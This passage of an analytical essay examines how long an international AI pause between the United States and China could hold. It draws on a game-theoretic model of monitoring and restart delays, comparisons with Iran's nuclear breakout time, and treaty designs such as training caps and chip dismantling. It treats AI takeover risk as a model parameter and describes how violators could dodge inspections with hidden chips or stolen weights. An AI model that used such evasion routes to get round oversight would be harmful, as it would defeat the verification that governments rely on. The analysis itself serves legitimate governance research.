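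Rearranged, this becomes m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R)). With Gan's payoffs, ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383. If the window halves, inspectors have to be twice as likely to find something each month.

Finally, both countries have to be willing to pay. Monitoring costs each of them η points for every unit of m, and neither will spend more than it gains from cooperating, which is C − R. An agreement can therefore work only if some level of monitoring satisfies

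ξ/w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, so the most monitoring either country would accept is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. The lower limit reaches that level when w is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. With no restart delay, the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause, and after that no level of monitoring is both sufficient and acceptable. At month 18, the lowest sufficient level still leaves each country with 1.044 points, slightly more than it would get from a race. At month 24 it leaves 0.699, and both would rather race.

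In the model, the agreement can hold before month 18.9, but it won't necessarily, because each government will still advance if it expects the other to.

Gan's standard for a working agreement is also low. At the start of the pause, the minimum sufficient monitoring would take an average of 31 months to produce a finding and would catch only 32% of violations in time, so 68% would succeed. The agreement holds because a country that gets 2.5 points from complying won't risk them for 3.2 when there is a one-in-three chance of ending up with 1.0. A defence minister who wanted a successful breakout to be unlikely would need much more monitoring. Cutting the chance of success to 10% at the start would take 0.192 findings a month, 3.5 times the most that either country would pay for.

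### What moves the date

The date of month 18.9 changes a great deal when Gan varies the inputs one at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which the agreement can work |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
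| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Never works |

The result for the restart delay is the most useful one for a state that wants to know how quickly it could recover. Each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. The baseline sets this delay to zero and has no separate decision delay, so the restart delay must also include the time leaders spend deciding.

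By the earlier hardware estimates, a country that kept its chips serving customers might return to training in days or a few weeks, and would lose perhaps four months of the agreement. If it had stored its chips and needed three months to install them, the last workable date would be about month 7. If it had kept only empty buildings and needed six months or more to get chips, the agreement couldn't work even at the start, because the longest workable delay in the model is 12 − 6.89 = 5.1 months.

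#### The cost of monitoring

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds through month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. After that, the leader would restart on schedule before a follower could catch up, so the game no longer applies.

But the cost of 27 points per unit is an invented number, and it implies a surprisingly high cost for reliable inspections. The monthly inspections in the earlier example, which find a violation in 18 days on average, would count in Gan's terms as roughly 1.6 findings a month, about 30 times as many as either country would find worth the cost. Inspections that good may well be difficult and might expose military secrets, but it isn't obvious that they would cost 30 times the whole benefit of avoiding a race. At a tenth of Gan's cost, the critical window would be about three weeks, and the catch-up time would stay above that for all 36 months. The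 dates therefore depend as much on the assumed cost of inspection as on computing power.

#### Safety research as part of the deal

The countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it. This makes a kept agreement safer and so more valuable, though it doesn't slow a violator down. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and will pay more for monitoring. In Gan's simulation, matched research cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional reduction to the game's 10% risk. The payoff from cooperation rises from 2.5 to 2.6, the critical window falls to 5.44 months, and the agreement can last until month 25.5.

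Checking the research would also add to the cost of monitoring, but the benefit remains as long as the total cost rises by less than 27%. Applying a reduction from a simulation with a 2.3% risk to a game with a 10% risk is rough, and Gan presents it as an illustration of the size of the effect.

#### Rivals with similar computing power

A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, because it does its own research and doesn't slow down as the gap closes. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement between such countries could begin, but by Gan's formula it would stop working after about five months.

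This matters for the United States and China because the baseline follower is extremely weak. To produce both a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, Gan has to give the follower only the research capacity that the leader could get from 1.7% of its compute. By the estimates given earlier, China has about two million H100-equivalents and the United States has 14 million, so China has about a seventh as much compute. Under Gan's assumption that four times the compute doubles the pace of research, that would give China almost 40% of America's research capacity, compared with 13% for the baseline follower. Gan's results for followers of about that strength suggest that an agreement would stop working after about four months.

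The comparison is crude because China has slower chips and less mature software, and neither country gives all its compute to research. Even so, the borrowed inputs don't fit the hardware figures very well. Either Chinese laboratories get much less out of their chips than American ones do, or they would need less than a year to catch up.

If two countries are equal in capability as well as compute, any secret advance puts the violator ahead at once, so catch-up time is no longer a meaningful measure. Gan then has to assume how large a lead would be decisive. The agreement can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead requires the progress that a country racing at full speed makes in the first 12 months, but it can't work at all if six months' progress is enough.

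### Freezing computing power

The only factor in Gan's equation that depends on the date, 2^(t/12), comes entirely from growing compute. If neither country added computing power during the pause, the factor would stay at 1. A violator that began adding chips only when it broke out would then need 12 months to catch up, whether it broke out in the first month or the fiftieth. If it couldn't add chips even then, Gan's published parameters give a catch-up time of about 15 months. Both times are well above the critical window, and in this model neither would shrink as the pause went on.

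Gan takes compute growth as given and suggests remedies such as faster detection as the pause goes on or an earlier scheduled restart, rather than a freeze. For Plan A, Forethought raises the idea of banning new data centres and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software. It leans towards starting that way, partly because a government can lift a ban on construction much more easily than it can persuade people to demolish valuable data centres. But it also thinks that improving AI by adding compute is probably safer than improving it through new methods, and that new methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

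That leak would weaken a freeze in Gan's model too. A method that halves the compute needed for research would help a violator about as much as doubling its chips. Amodei guessed in 2025 that methods were improving fourfold a year. If that continued, a violator with access to the new methods would gain as much from them as it does from Gan's assumed growth in compute, and the time to respond would shrink just as fast even if every data centre were frozen. Progress in methods would probably slow if the laboratories weren't developing stronger models, but a freeze would still have to cover some research as well as construction. It would also have to limit total computing power, since replacing old chips with better ones raises the total without adding chips.

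The agreement would stay workable for longer if compute grew more slowly, even without a complete freeze. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which is close to Plan A's growth rate for 2030 to 2033, but the pause in Plan A runs from 2035 to 2040. In those years, according to the Plan A supplement that Forethought quotes, compute grows by only about 25% to 100% a year. If Gan's equations are refitted to those rates, with the same lead and the same initial catch-up time, the last workable month is roughly month 35 at the fastest rate and month 51 in the middle of the range. At the slowest rate, the agreement would outlast the five-year pause by years. On Gan's other assumptions, then, Plan A's pause might or might not last its full term, but it would last much longer than in the baseline.

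### What counts as losing

In the model, the restrained leader loses its position as soon as the follower passes the level at which the leader stopped, but Gan points out that the simulation doesn't bear this out. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for the whole 36 months, the follower passes the leader after a year. It then has nobody to copy, and its own research moves at 13% of the leader's pace. When the 36 months end, the leader restarts with 64 times its original compute and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. The scale runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

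Gan's dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use its better models before the leader recovers. If only the first to finish gains a decisive advantage, the follower's breakout is no threat, and the danger is that the leader breaks out. The baseline assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated, however late in the pause. That is generous, because the leader's compute is growing too. When Gan lets this response time shrink in the same way, the last workable month falls from 18.9 to 12.4. If the leader would have to finish the whole scale before its breakout was decisive, the leader's window alone would allow the agreement to last until month 22.8.

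Gan assumes, following the AI Futures Project, that AI could go from the bottom of the scale to the top in 18 months of racing at full speed. The last workable date depends little on this assumption. Doubling the time to 36 months moves the date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

The game also leaves out several difficulties of real monitoring. Every finding is true and public, so no government has to decide whether an alarm is false. Inspections cost money but never expose secrets that would help an enemy. Each government chooses once, and a country that has started to advance can't stop. False alarms would probably make cooperation harder, but repeated rounds might make it easier, because a country that expected to renew the agreement many times would have more to lose by cheating.

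The paper is a single-author preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, then checked the output. The critical window follows from the payoffs in a few lines of arithmetic, so errors in the dates are more likely to come from the assumptions than from the mathematics. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The finding that a later breakout takes less time is more reliable than the dates, and it holds as long as a violator can use the new compute.

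### When racing is too dangerous to threaten

The payoffs in the game assume a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race. The simulation behind the rest of the model uses a much higher risk. Its inputs include the AI Futures Project's example of a 75% chance that advancing at full speed ends in an AI takeover, and the risk reaches 80% if the follower races too.

At 80%, the threat to restart is no longer believable. The control a country could win back by racing is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points, which is less than the 0.6 it would have to spend on development, even before counting the extra danger. A government that caught its rival cheating would therefore do better to keep waiting, and if the rival knows this, no amount of monitoring will deter it.

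In Gan's model the problem eases with time, because both countries do safety research during the pause, which makes a race less deadly. The threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement then works until month 10.4. Something other than the fear of a restart would have to sustain the agreement for the first six months.

If the risk is lower, the agreement fails sooner than in the baseline. When an advance at full speed carries a 25% risk, a race between the two countries carries a 28% risk, and the threat to restart is credible from the first day. But the countries have less to gain from cooperating, so they will pay less for monitoring. The agreement stops working after month 0.1, or after month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. The baseline agreement lasts 18.9 months, which depends on the danger being high enough to make a pause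 worthwhile but low enough to make the threat of ending it believable.

This is awkward for any state that slows down because it thinks frontier AI is dangerous. The better its reasons for pausing, the less a rival has to fear that it will resume. Forethought raises a similar doubt about Plan A, under which a country is supposed to answer a violation by destroying the violator's data centres and can expect to lose its own in return. The losses would be immediate and enormous, the violator might already have copied its models elsewhere, and the president who had to give the order might not be the one who made the threat. A state would lose much less by restarting its own laboratories, so that threat is easier to believe, but the state would still have to decide after deterrence had failed, when carrying out the threat may only make things worse.

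Governments don't always decide by adding up payoffs like Gan's. Kennedy resumed nuclear testing in 1961 for political reasons, not because his advisers saw an urgent need. A rival that remembered this might find an American threat to restart more credible than it is in the model. But Kennedy was risking some fallout over Nevada, which is much less of a deterrent than an 80% chance of catastrophe.

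## Where the comparison with uranium enrichment fails

A proposal posted online shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 would set the limits of an AI pause the way the Iran deal set limits on enrichment. Governments would decide how long a violator should need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, then choose limits that make it take that long. The proposed breakout time is two to three years.

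Its author thinks that banning only dangerous models, meaning those that could improve themselves without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack, would leave governments too little time to react. A model can be safe to use and still be so good at AI research that a violator could use it to build a dangerous successor within months. The author wants a true breakout time of at least one year, because governments react slowly, but expects any estimate to be poor. If the estimate were three years and the true breakout time were one, there would still be time to act.

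The limits would change with events. If somebody leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority running the pause could order companies to delete the strongest permitted model. It could also reduce the number of chips anyone may hold. The author thinks self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current pace, so today's best models already fail the test. The author therefore suggests deleting the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

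Even that might not be enough. The author estimates that the best open models, which nobody can recall, are six to eight months behind the best closed ones. Going back to their level would lengthen a breakout time of one to two years to 18 to 32 months at the current pace. A violator with fewer chips than today's whole industry would take longer, but its staff would remember much of how the deleted models were built. The adjustable limit also gives a country with weaker models an odd incentive to publish an efficient training method, since doing so could force its rival to delete a better model.

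### No agreed finish line

The proposal draws on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which compares training a model to enriching uranium. Both are slow and expensive, and both depend on an input that few suppliers can make. AI may even be easier to control in this respect, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear exporters restrict. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the same comparison to argue for an international AI agency and an agreement on chips.

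A breakout calculation also needs an end point. For Iran it was 25 kg of U-235. That figure was partly a convention, but governments accepted it and inspectors could weigh uranium. The AI proposal has two end points, self-improvement and help with biological attacks, which might be years apart. Neither is the point at which one state gains a decisive advantage over another, and a model that helps terrorists make a virus endangers its owner too.

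AI also "escapes easy counting", as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. A treaty could instead count the operations used in training, and Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose limits on them in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in capabilities or methods could weaken it.

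Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model as good as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). That is a speedup of about 2.5 times a year, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb hardly changes.

### Progress that speeds up progress

A better AI model can help build the next one, whereas enriched uranium doesn't enrich more uranium. The second half of the progress toward a dangerous model may therefore take much less time than the first.

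Iran's progress was also uneven, because enriching uranium from 20% to 90% takes far less work than enriching natural uranium to 3.5%. But the formula for separative work accounts for this exactly. Nobody has an equivalent formula for AI, so two governments could agree on the end point and still disagree by years about how close a given model is to it.

### Capacity in daily use

Iran could accept 5,060 centrifuges because it didn't need to make reactor fuel on an industrial scale. By contrast, the chips that could train a forbidden model already run AI services that answer questions and write software for paying customers.

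The training run in the earlier example, with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, takes about 14.5 million chip-days on H100s. If governments wanted that run to take two years, a country could keep only about 20,000 H100-equivalents. That is 1% of China's estimated stock and 0.14% of America's. Developing a dangerous model might take many runs of that size, which would allow a higher limit, but better methods would then lower it again.

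If an agreement let a country keep more chips to serve its customers, inspections would help detect a breakout but wouldn't slow it, because the country could soon return the chips to training. Negotiators dealt with the same problem in Iran by cutting enrichment capacity as well as monitoring it. An AI agreement that cut computing capacity by the amount calculated above would shut down most of the AI industry.

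### Copies

A state that steals a bomb design still has to enrich uranium, but one that steals a model's weights has the trained model and needs only enough chips to run it. Sastry and colleagues find no clear nuclear parallel to the release of model weights, which lets anyone with moderate skill avoid the cost of training. A breakout time based on chips could therefore fall from months to days after one theft.

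*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that with current cybersecurity, companies can't stop a determined state from stealing their models. But if a violator trained a better model in secret, the restrained state might also be able to steal it and regain its position without repeating the training. No state could have responded to an Iranian bomb this way, because enriched uranium can't be copied.

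### Two rivals who could both break out

The nuclear deal limited Iran's programme but not those of the other parties. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have to bind both, and each would worry about the other's breakout time.

Countries might need different chip limits to have the same breakout time. If American methods needed half as much computation as Chinese ones to reach the forbidden level, a two-year breakout time for both countries would require the United States to hold half as many chips as China. An American government would be unlikely to accept that. China might also reject equal chip limits, since they would preserve the American advantage in methods.

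*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss a similar dispute. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to place nuclear technology under international control. According to one of the reviewed works, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

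In Gan's model, when two countries have equally good AI systems, the time each has to respond depends on how large a lead would be decisive, and it shrinks as compute grows. If 18 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, each country has 18 months to respond at the start, 11.2 months after one year and 6.5 after two. If nine months of progress would be enough, those figures fall to 9, 5.1 and 2.7 months. Two governments that agree on every chip count could therefore still plan for very different deadlines if they disagree about how large a lead would be decisive.

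### Stopping a violator and matching one

Iran's breakout time was how long other governments had to stop it. Sabotage or bombing could have worked even in the last month before Iran finished, and neither required those governments to enrich uranium themselves. A state that has paused its AI development and can't stop a violator has to build something itself while the violator keeps working.

Its deadline is therefore earlier, and the result depends on how fast it can go. If the violator has a head start of h months, and the restrained state then advances k times as fast, the restrained state draws level after

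h / (k − 1) months.

If the violator has a six-month head start, a state that restarts catches up in six months at twice the violator's speed and in two years at 1.25 times its speed. At equal speed it never catches up. Restarting then only stops the lead from growing in months, and if AI progress is accelerating, the gap in capability keeps growing. A rival six months behind has half the leader's capability when capability doubles every six months, but only an eighth when it doubles every two months.

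Stopping a violator can restore an agreement, but matching the violator ends the pause for both sides. A breakout time that accounts for matching depends on both the violator and how well the other side has kept its chips, staff and methods ready.

The September proposal is designed for a stop and would allow attacks on a rogue programme's data centres. Others would extend the threat of such attacks to the great powers. Hatz describes a 2025 plan by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power deters a bid for dominance by threatening to disable the other's AI infrastructure.

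Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless computing, and they aren't sure that cyberattacks would work. They add that either government might risk war if it expected to lose decisively, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis. A breakout-time estimate like the one used for Iran therefore suits a small programme in a weaker country. The United States and China would mostly have to plan on matching each other.

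The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* reaches a similar view from different premises. It argues that nuclear arms control is a good model for setting limits on AI but not for enforcing them, because centrifuges sit in visible plants while data, algorithms and talent are spread across the world economy. The paper understates how visible the largest data centres are, and finding one is much easier than forcing a nuclear-armed state to switch it off.

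### Would a temporary lead be decisive?

All this matters most if a short lead could become permanent. Writers on AI strategy call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it as the ability to get one's way across all forms of power and keep that position indefinitely.

The argument that a lead could be decisive depends on AI progress accelerating. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In that case, AI might go from roughly as capable as people to far more capable in a few months. He expects the resulting military advantage to overcome even nuclear deterrence.

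That last claim is the weakest. As *Demonstrating Restraint* points out, the leading state would have to be confident that it could reduce the damage from nuclear retaliation to an acceptable level, and many difficult technical conditions would have to hold at once. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent AI's attempts to limit that damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that military strength depends largely on having many weapons, such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics may limit how quickly AI can make them.

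Experience so far is also evidence against a lasting lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that America hasn't gained a durable lead in capability from its advantages in compute and money, even though it attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. But this experience will be a poor guide to the future if AI begins to do most AI research.

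#### How fast AI could improve itself

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the equation that many models of self-improvement use:

dA/dt = kAʳ.

A is AI capability, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly better AI speeds up its own improvement. If r is 1, every doubling of capability takes the same time. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

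The table shows how this affects breakout time, using invented numbers for every input. It assumes that a violator needs four doublings and that the first takes six months. The last column adds two years to turn the new models into weapons and deploy them.

| r | Four doublings (months) | Last two doublings only (months) | Four doublings, then weapons (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 5 | 39 |
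| 1 | 24 | 12 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 29 | 67 |

A violator that starts halfway needs five months if r is 1.5 and 29 months if r is 0.5. The September proposal assumes that progress speeds up near the end. If r is below 1 instead, the last steps are the slowest and the proposal's limits are stricter than necessary.

Taken literally, the equation with r at 1.5 gives infinite capability after about 20 months. Ord explains that this would require the "generation time", the time one cycle of AI improving AI takes, to fall towards zero. Training and testing take time, so he expects faster-than-exponential progress to end once developers can't shorten the cycle any further. But the fourth doubling in the table still takes two months, so the violator might complete a breakout before that limit matters.

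Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether AI progress would now accelerate with no growth in chips or staff, which corresponds to r above 1 for the efficiency of AI methods. They calculate that acceleration would require a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at about 9%, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, but find that this gain has been rising.

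The test fits a secret programme well, because such a programme would have a fixed supply of hidden chips and few new recruits. At 9%, its progress would slow down after the easiest improvements. Above 15%, its progress would speed up without more chips, and inspectors who watched only chip deliveries would not notice.

Bottlenecks could prevent this acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues list shortages of data, chips for experiments, and people with the judgement that AI still lacks. A small secret programme would probably run short of these chips before a large open one. AI might also get better at improving AI without getting much better at anything else, in which case the acceleration would bring little military or economic power. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) surveys similar doubts, including some about physical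 limits and the growth assumptions behind such forecasts.

On this evidence, a lead of a few months probably wouldn't be decisive today. The 9% estimate is too uncertain, and too close to 15%, to give much confidence about a pause that begins in 2028. A government might also act because it fears a decisive lead, even if that fear is mistaken, and Rendall and colleagues warn that such fears could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

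If a state must build weapons to gain an advantage from AI, the relevant breakout time is years, and much of the work would happen in factories that satellites can see. In Iran's case, by contrast, the later steps towards a bomb were easier to hide than enrichment. If better models are enough by themselves, the breakout time is much shorter, and most of the work would happen inside data centres.

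### What can be kept

Hatz argues that a nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts and shows which methods won't carry over. Three parts of the Iran calculation remain useful for AI.

One way to set the limits is to start from the time a response takes and work back. In the earlier examples, three monthly alarms took 75 days, Kennedy's decision took six, and a restart followed by a training run took 43, for a total of 124 days. A violator would need longer than this for the example run only if it had fewer than about 117,000 H100-equivalents of hidden chips, or 58,000 if it had a private method that halved the computation. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China is 290,000, so the two governments would need far better records before they could rely on such a limit.

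The Iran deal also counted the stockpile and the centrifuges together, because limiting only one would have left Iran within a few months of a bomb. A trained AI model stores work already done, much as low-enriched uranium does. The September proposal treats it this way, suggesting that allowing GPT-6 with a given number of chips might leave the same breakout time as allowing an older, weaker model with twice as many. The idea is sound, but nobody has measured how many extra chips make up for a weaker model.

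The IAEA's practice of stating a worst case also applies to AI. An estimate of AI breakout time could assume a skilled team, the best known methods and a stolen copy of the strongest model, just as the agency's conversion times assume that a state has finished its preparations. Governments should publish these assumptions with the estimate, because readers may otherwise mistake the worst case for a forecast.

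### One number, a range or a distribution

A single breakout time was tolerable for Iran because the main uncertainties changed it by a few months. Estimates for AI should at least be ranges, with a separate range for each end point, because an average of "four months to a better model" and "four years to a military advantage" would not be a useful estimate of either.

For a given end point, a probability distribution is more useful for choosing limits. Suppose a response takes six months, the true breakout time has a 1 in 20 chance of being less than a third of the estimate, and the estimate is as likely to be double the true time as half of it (a log-normal distribution).

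| Estimated breakout time | Chance that six months is too slow | The same, if large errors are more likely |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 15% | 30% |
| Two years | 2% | 14% |
| Three years | 0.4% | 8% |

In the last column, the chance of such a large error rises from one in 20 to one in five. A third year adds little safety in the middle column and may not be worth deleting another generation of models, but it still removes a substantial risk in the last column. A single number or a plain range of one to three years would not show this choice.

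Nobody has data that would show which column is more accurate. Planners can put reasonable probabilities on chip counts and training times, but any probability they give for the size of a decisive lead is mostly opinion. They would do better to calculate a separate distribution for each assumption about that lead than to combine the assumptions into one curve.

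## How agreements can be designed to be undone safely

If a government can lift its limit on AI training within two weeks, it is well protected if its rival cheats. But the rival knows that training could resume that quickly, so it has little reason to relax. If both countries destroyed their chips, each would have better evidence that the other had stopped, but a country that was wrong about this might need years to recover.

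Robert Jervis described the underlying problem in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978). Many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so two states that only want to be left alone can still end up in an arms race. Jervis argued that a state cooperates more readily when it could withstand being cheated. The dilemma is also milder when defence is easier than attack, and when others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That last condition is hard to meet for frontier AI, because the same chips can run models for customers or train a forbidden model.

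Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a state can show it isn't waiting to exploit others by sending a costly signal, a concession that an untrustworthy state would find too dangerous to copy. A promise proves little, since an untrustworthy state would make the same one. Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed under the INF Treaty to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would also cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops, whatever the West did.

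Evan Montgomery's "Breaking Out of the Security Dilemma" (2006) argues that a concession large enough to convince a suspicious rival is usually large enough to endanger the state that makes it, if the rival turns out to be aggressive. A smaller concession is safe but proves little. Montgomery finds that states can avoid this problem only under narrow conditions, in which a state can give up its means of attack and keep its means of defence.

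### When a middle course exists

For an AI pause, a middle course would be a restart delay long enough to deter a state that only pretends to stop, but short enough to protect one that is sincere. Suppose a pretender hopes to gain a head start of h months over a rival that has relaxed. Each month the pretender needs for its own restart takes a month off that head start, so pretending is pointless if its restart delay is at least h. A sincere state has to notice a breakout, decide and restart before the breakout succeeds. The delay must therefore satisfy

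h ≤ restart delay < breakout time − detection delay − decision delay.

In an invented example, a pretender hopes to gain four months, the breakout time is 12 months, and detection and decision together take five. Any delay from four months to just under seven would then work. If the breakout time is only eight months, a safe delay has to be under three months, which is too short to deter the pretender. Faster detection lets a sincere state accept a longer delay and leaves a pretender less to gain.

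This treats the rival's breakout time as fixed. If the same delay binds both sides, a violator also has to spend those months reinstalling chips or rebuilding data centres, probably where inspectors can see it. In that case, a longer delay makes neither side less safe. The danger comes when a violator can avoid the delay, most obviously by using secret chips.

The main proposals for restraint set very different delays. The table combines their terms with the earlier estimates of how fast chips can return to training.

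| Design | Breakout time | Restart delay |
|---|---|---|
| One state slows while it is ahead | The rival, which has promised nothing, catches up in perhaps seven to 12 months | Days to a few weeks for the state that slowed |
| Both cap training and track their chips | Months for either side, because the chips keep running | Days to a few weeks for either side, unless it must give up its chips to leave |
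| Both dismantle chips and factories | A decade or more for either side, but possibly months with hidden chips | A decade or more for either side |
| Both add compute but destroy it if the deal fails, and keep a reserve | Short, and shorter every year, until the destruction; afterwards, limited by the reserve | Days to a few weeks before the destruction; afterwards, up to three months to install the reserve |

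### Slowing only while ahead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing dangerous models, includes a form of unilateral restraint. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

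If a company without a lead stops by itself, a competitor builds the dangerous model at about the time the company would have, perhaps with less care. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about countries. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

A government could use the same rule to work out how much of its lead to give up. If it is seven months ahead and wants to keep two months to notice a sprint and restart, it can give up five. But the AI Futures Project's estimate of the American lead ranges from four to eight months. If the true lead were four months, a government that gave up five, thinking it had two left, would already be a month behind.

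The rule also does little to reassure anyone. Outsiders can't check what the leader counts as a significant lead, and the leader has an incentive to conclude that it has none. If three companies each think the others are close behind, none of them pauses. A rival government would also notice that the leader intends to speed up as soon as the rival gets close.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks a unilateral start could still lead to a bargain. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he argues that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Since much of China's progress builds on American work, he expects an American slowdown to slow China too. NIPP, a security think tank, argues instead that China gains most by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. How far China would slow depends on how much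 of its progress comes from diffusion. Even if that share were 80%, as in Gan's model, China would catch up with a halted leader within a year.

### Caps on training, with tracked chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Their draft agreement would let people go on using today's models but stop developers from training stronger ones. The United States and China would lead it, and it has three numerical limits:

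- No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- No one may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside a monitored facility.

DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations as the limit on training allows, and the 5 × 10²⁶ run used as an example in earlier sections would take 500 times as many. The limit on chips is low enough to support the limit on training, because sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴.

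The draft also bans research that would make general AI systems more capable. If methods kept improving threefold each year, the rate the draft cites, a training run at the limit in three years would match one 27 times larger using today's methods. According to the draft, inspectors could watch the researchers because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods in the smaller runs that remain legal.

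This design stops the most dangerous work but keeps most of the existing benefits of AI. Owners keep earning money from their chips, so they lose less than if they had to scrap them. Governments could also start with the parts they can already check, such as the location of large data centres.

The weakness is that a working data centre can soon go back to training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that existing chips may make breakout time too short for other countries to intervene, but they are optimistic that strong verification and willingness to enforce the rules would be enough to stop rogue states. That may be true of a small country with a few thousand chips, but it is harder to believe of the United States or China, since neither could easily force the other to switch off a data centre.

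The rules for leaving make this problem worse. Under the MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft, a state that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. If it then races towards superintelligence, the members may respond with sanctions, cyberattacks, or the seizure or disabling of its hardware. These terms are meant to protect the other members and give the departing state no way to recover its position. A state that left lawfully would lose its chips, but if it expelled the inspectors instead, it would keep them and could be training within weeks. The draft therefore relies on its members to make expelling the inspectors worse for a state than leaving lawfully.

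It also has no date for a return to normal development. The limits might end once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), experts agreed that the methods worked, and a jointly monitored development project existed. These conditions make sense for preventing an unsafe restart. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who come to believe a secret project will reach superintelligence anyway could abandon the agreement and build it themselves.

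### Dismantling the chip supply

Governments could lengthen breakout time much further by decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make replacements. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Its rivals would have years to notice and object, and wouldn't have to be ready to restart within weeks themselves.

The chip industry is unusually easy to interrupt. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the smallest features on advanced chips. TSMC makes almost all the processors at a couple of plants, and three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. The MIRI team adds that chips wear out and become obsolete, so hidden ones would lose value over time. No country could quietly rebuild this industry, so dismantling it is the most convincing signal that a government doesn't plan to cheat, because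 a cheater would be destroying the equipment it needed most.

A hidden stock matters more when everyone else has little or no compute. Suppose a violator has concealed 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish the 5 × 10²⁶ run in 145 days. If the United States still had 14 million, it would have 140 times as much compute as the violator and could respond quickly. If it had kept one million, it would have ten times as much. If it had kept none, the violator might have the only frontier programme for a decade.

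Better methods would add to the danger. Even if a ban on research limited efficiency gains to tenfold over a decade, 100,000 chips could by the end do work that needed a million at the start.

Dismantling would also cost far more than a pause. Companies would lose data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and their customers would lose the services that run on them. Scher and colleagues left this option out of their draft partly to preserve the safe use of current models.

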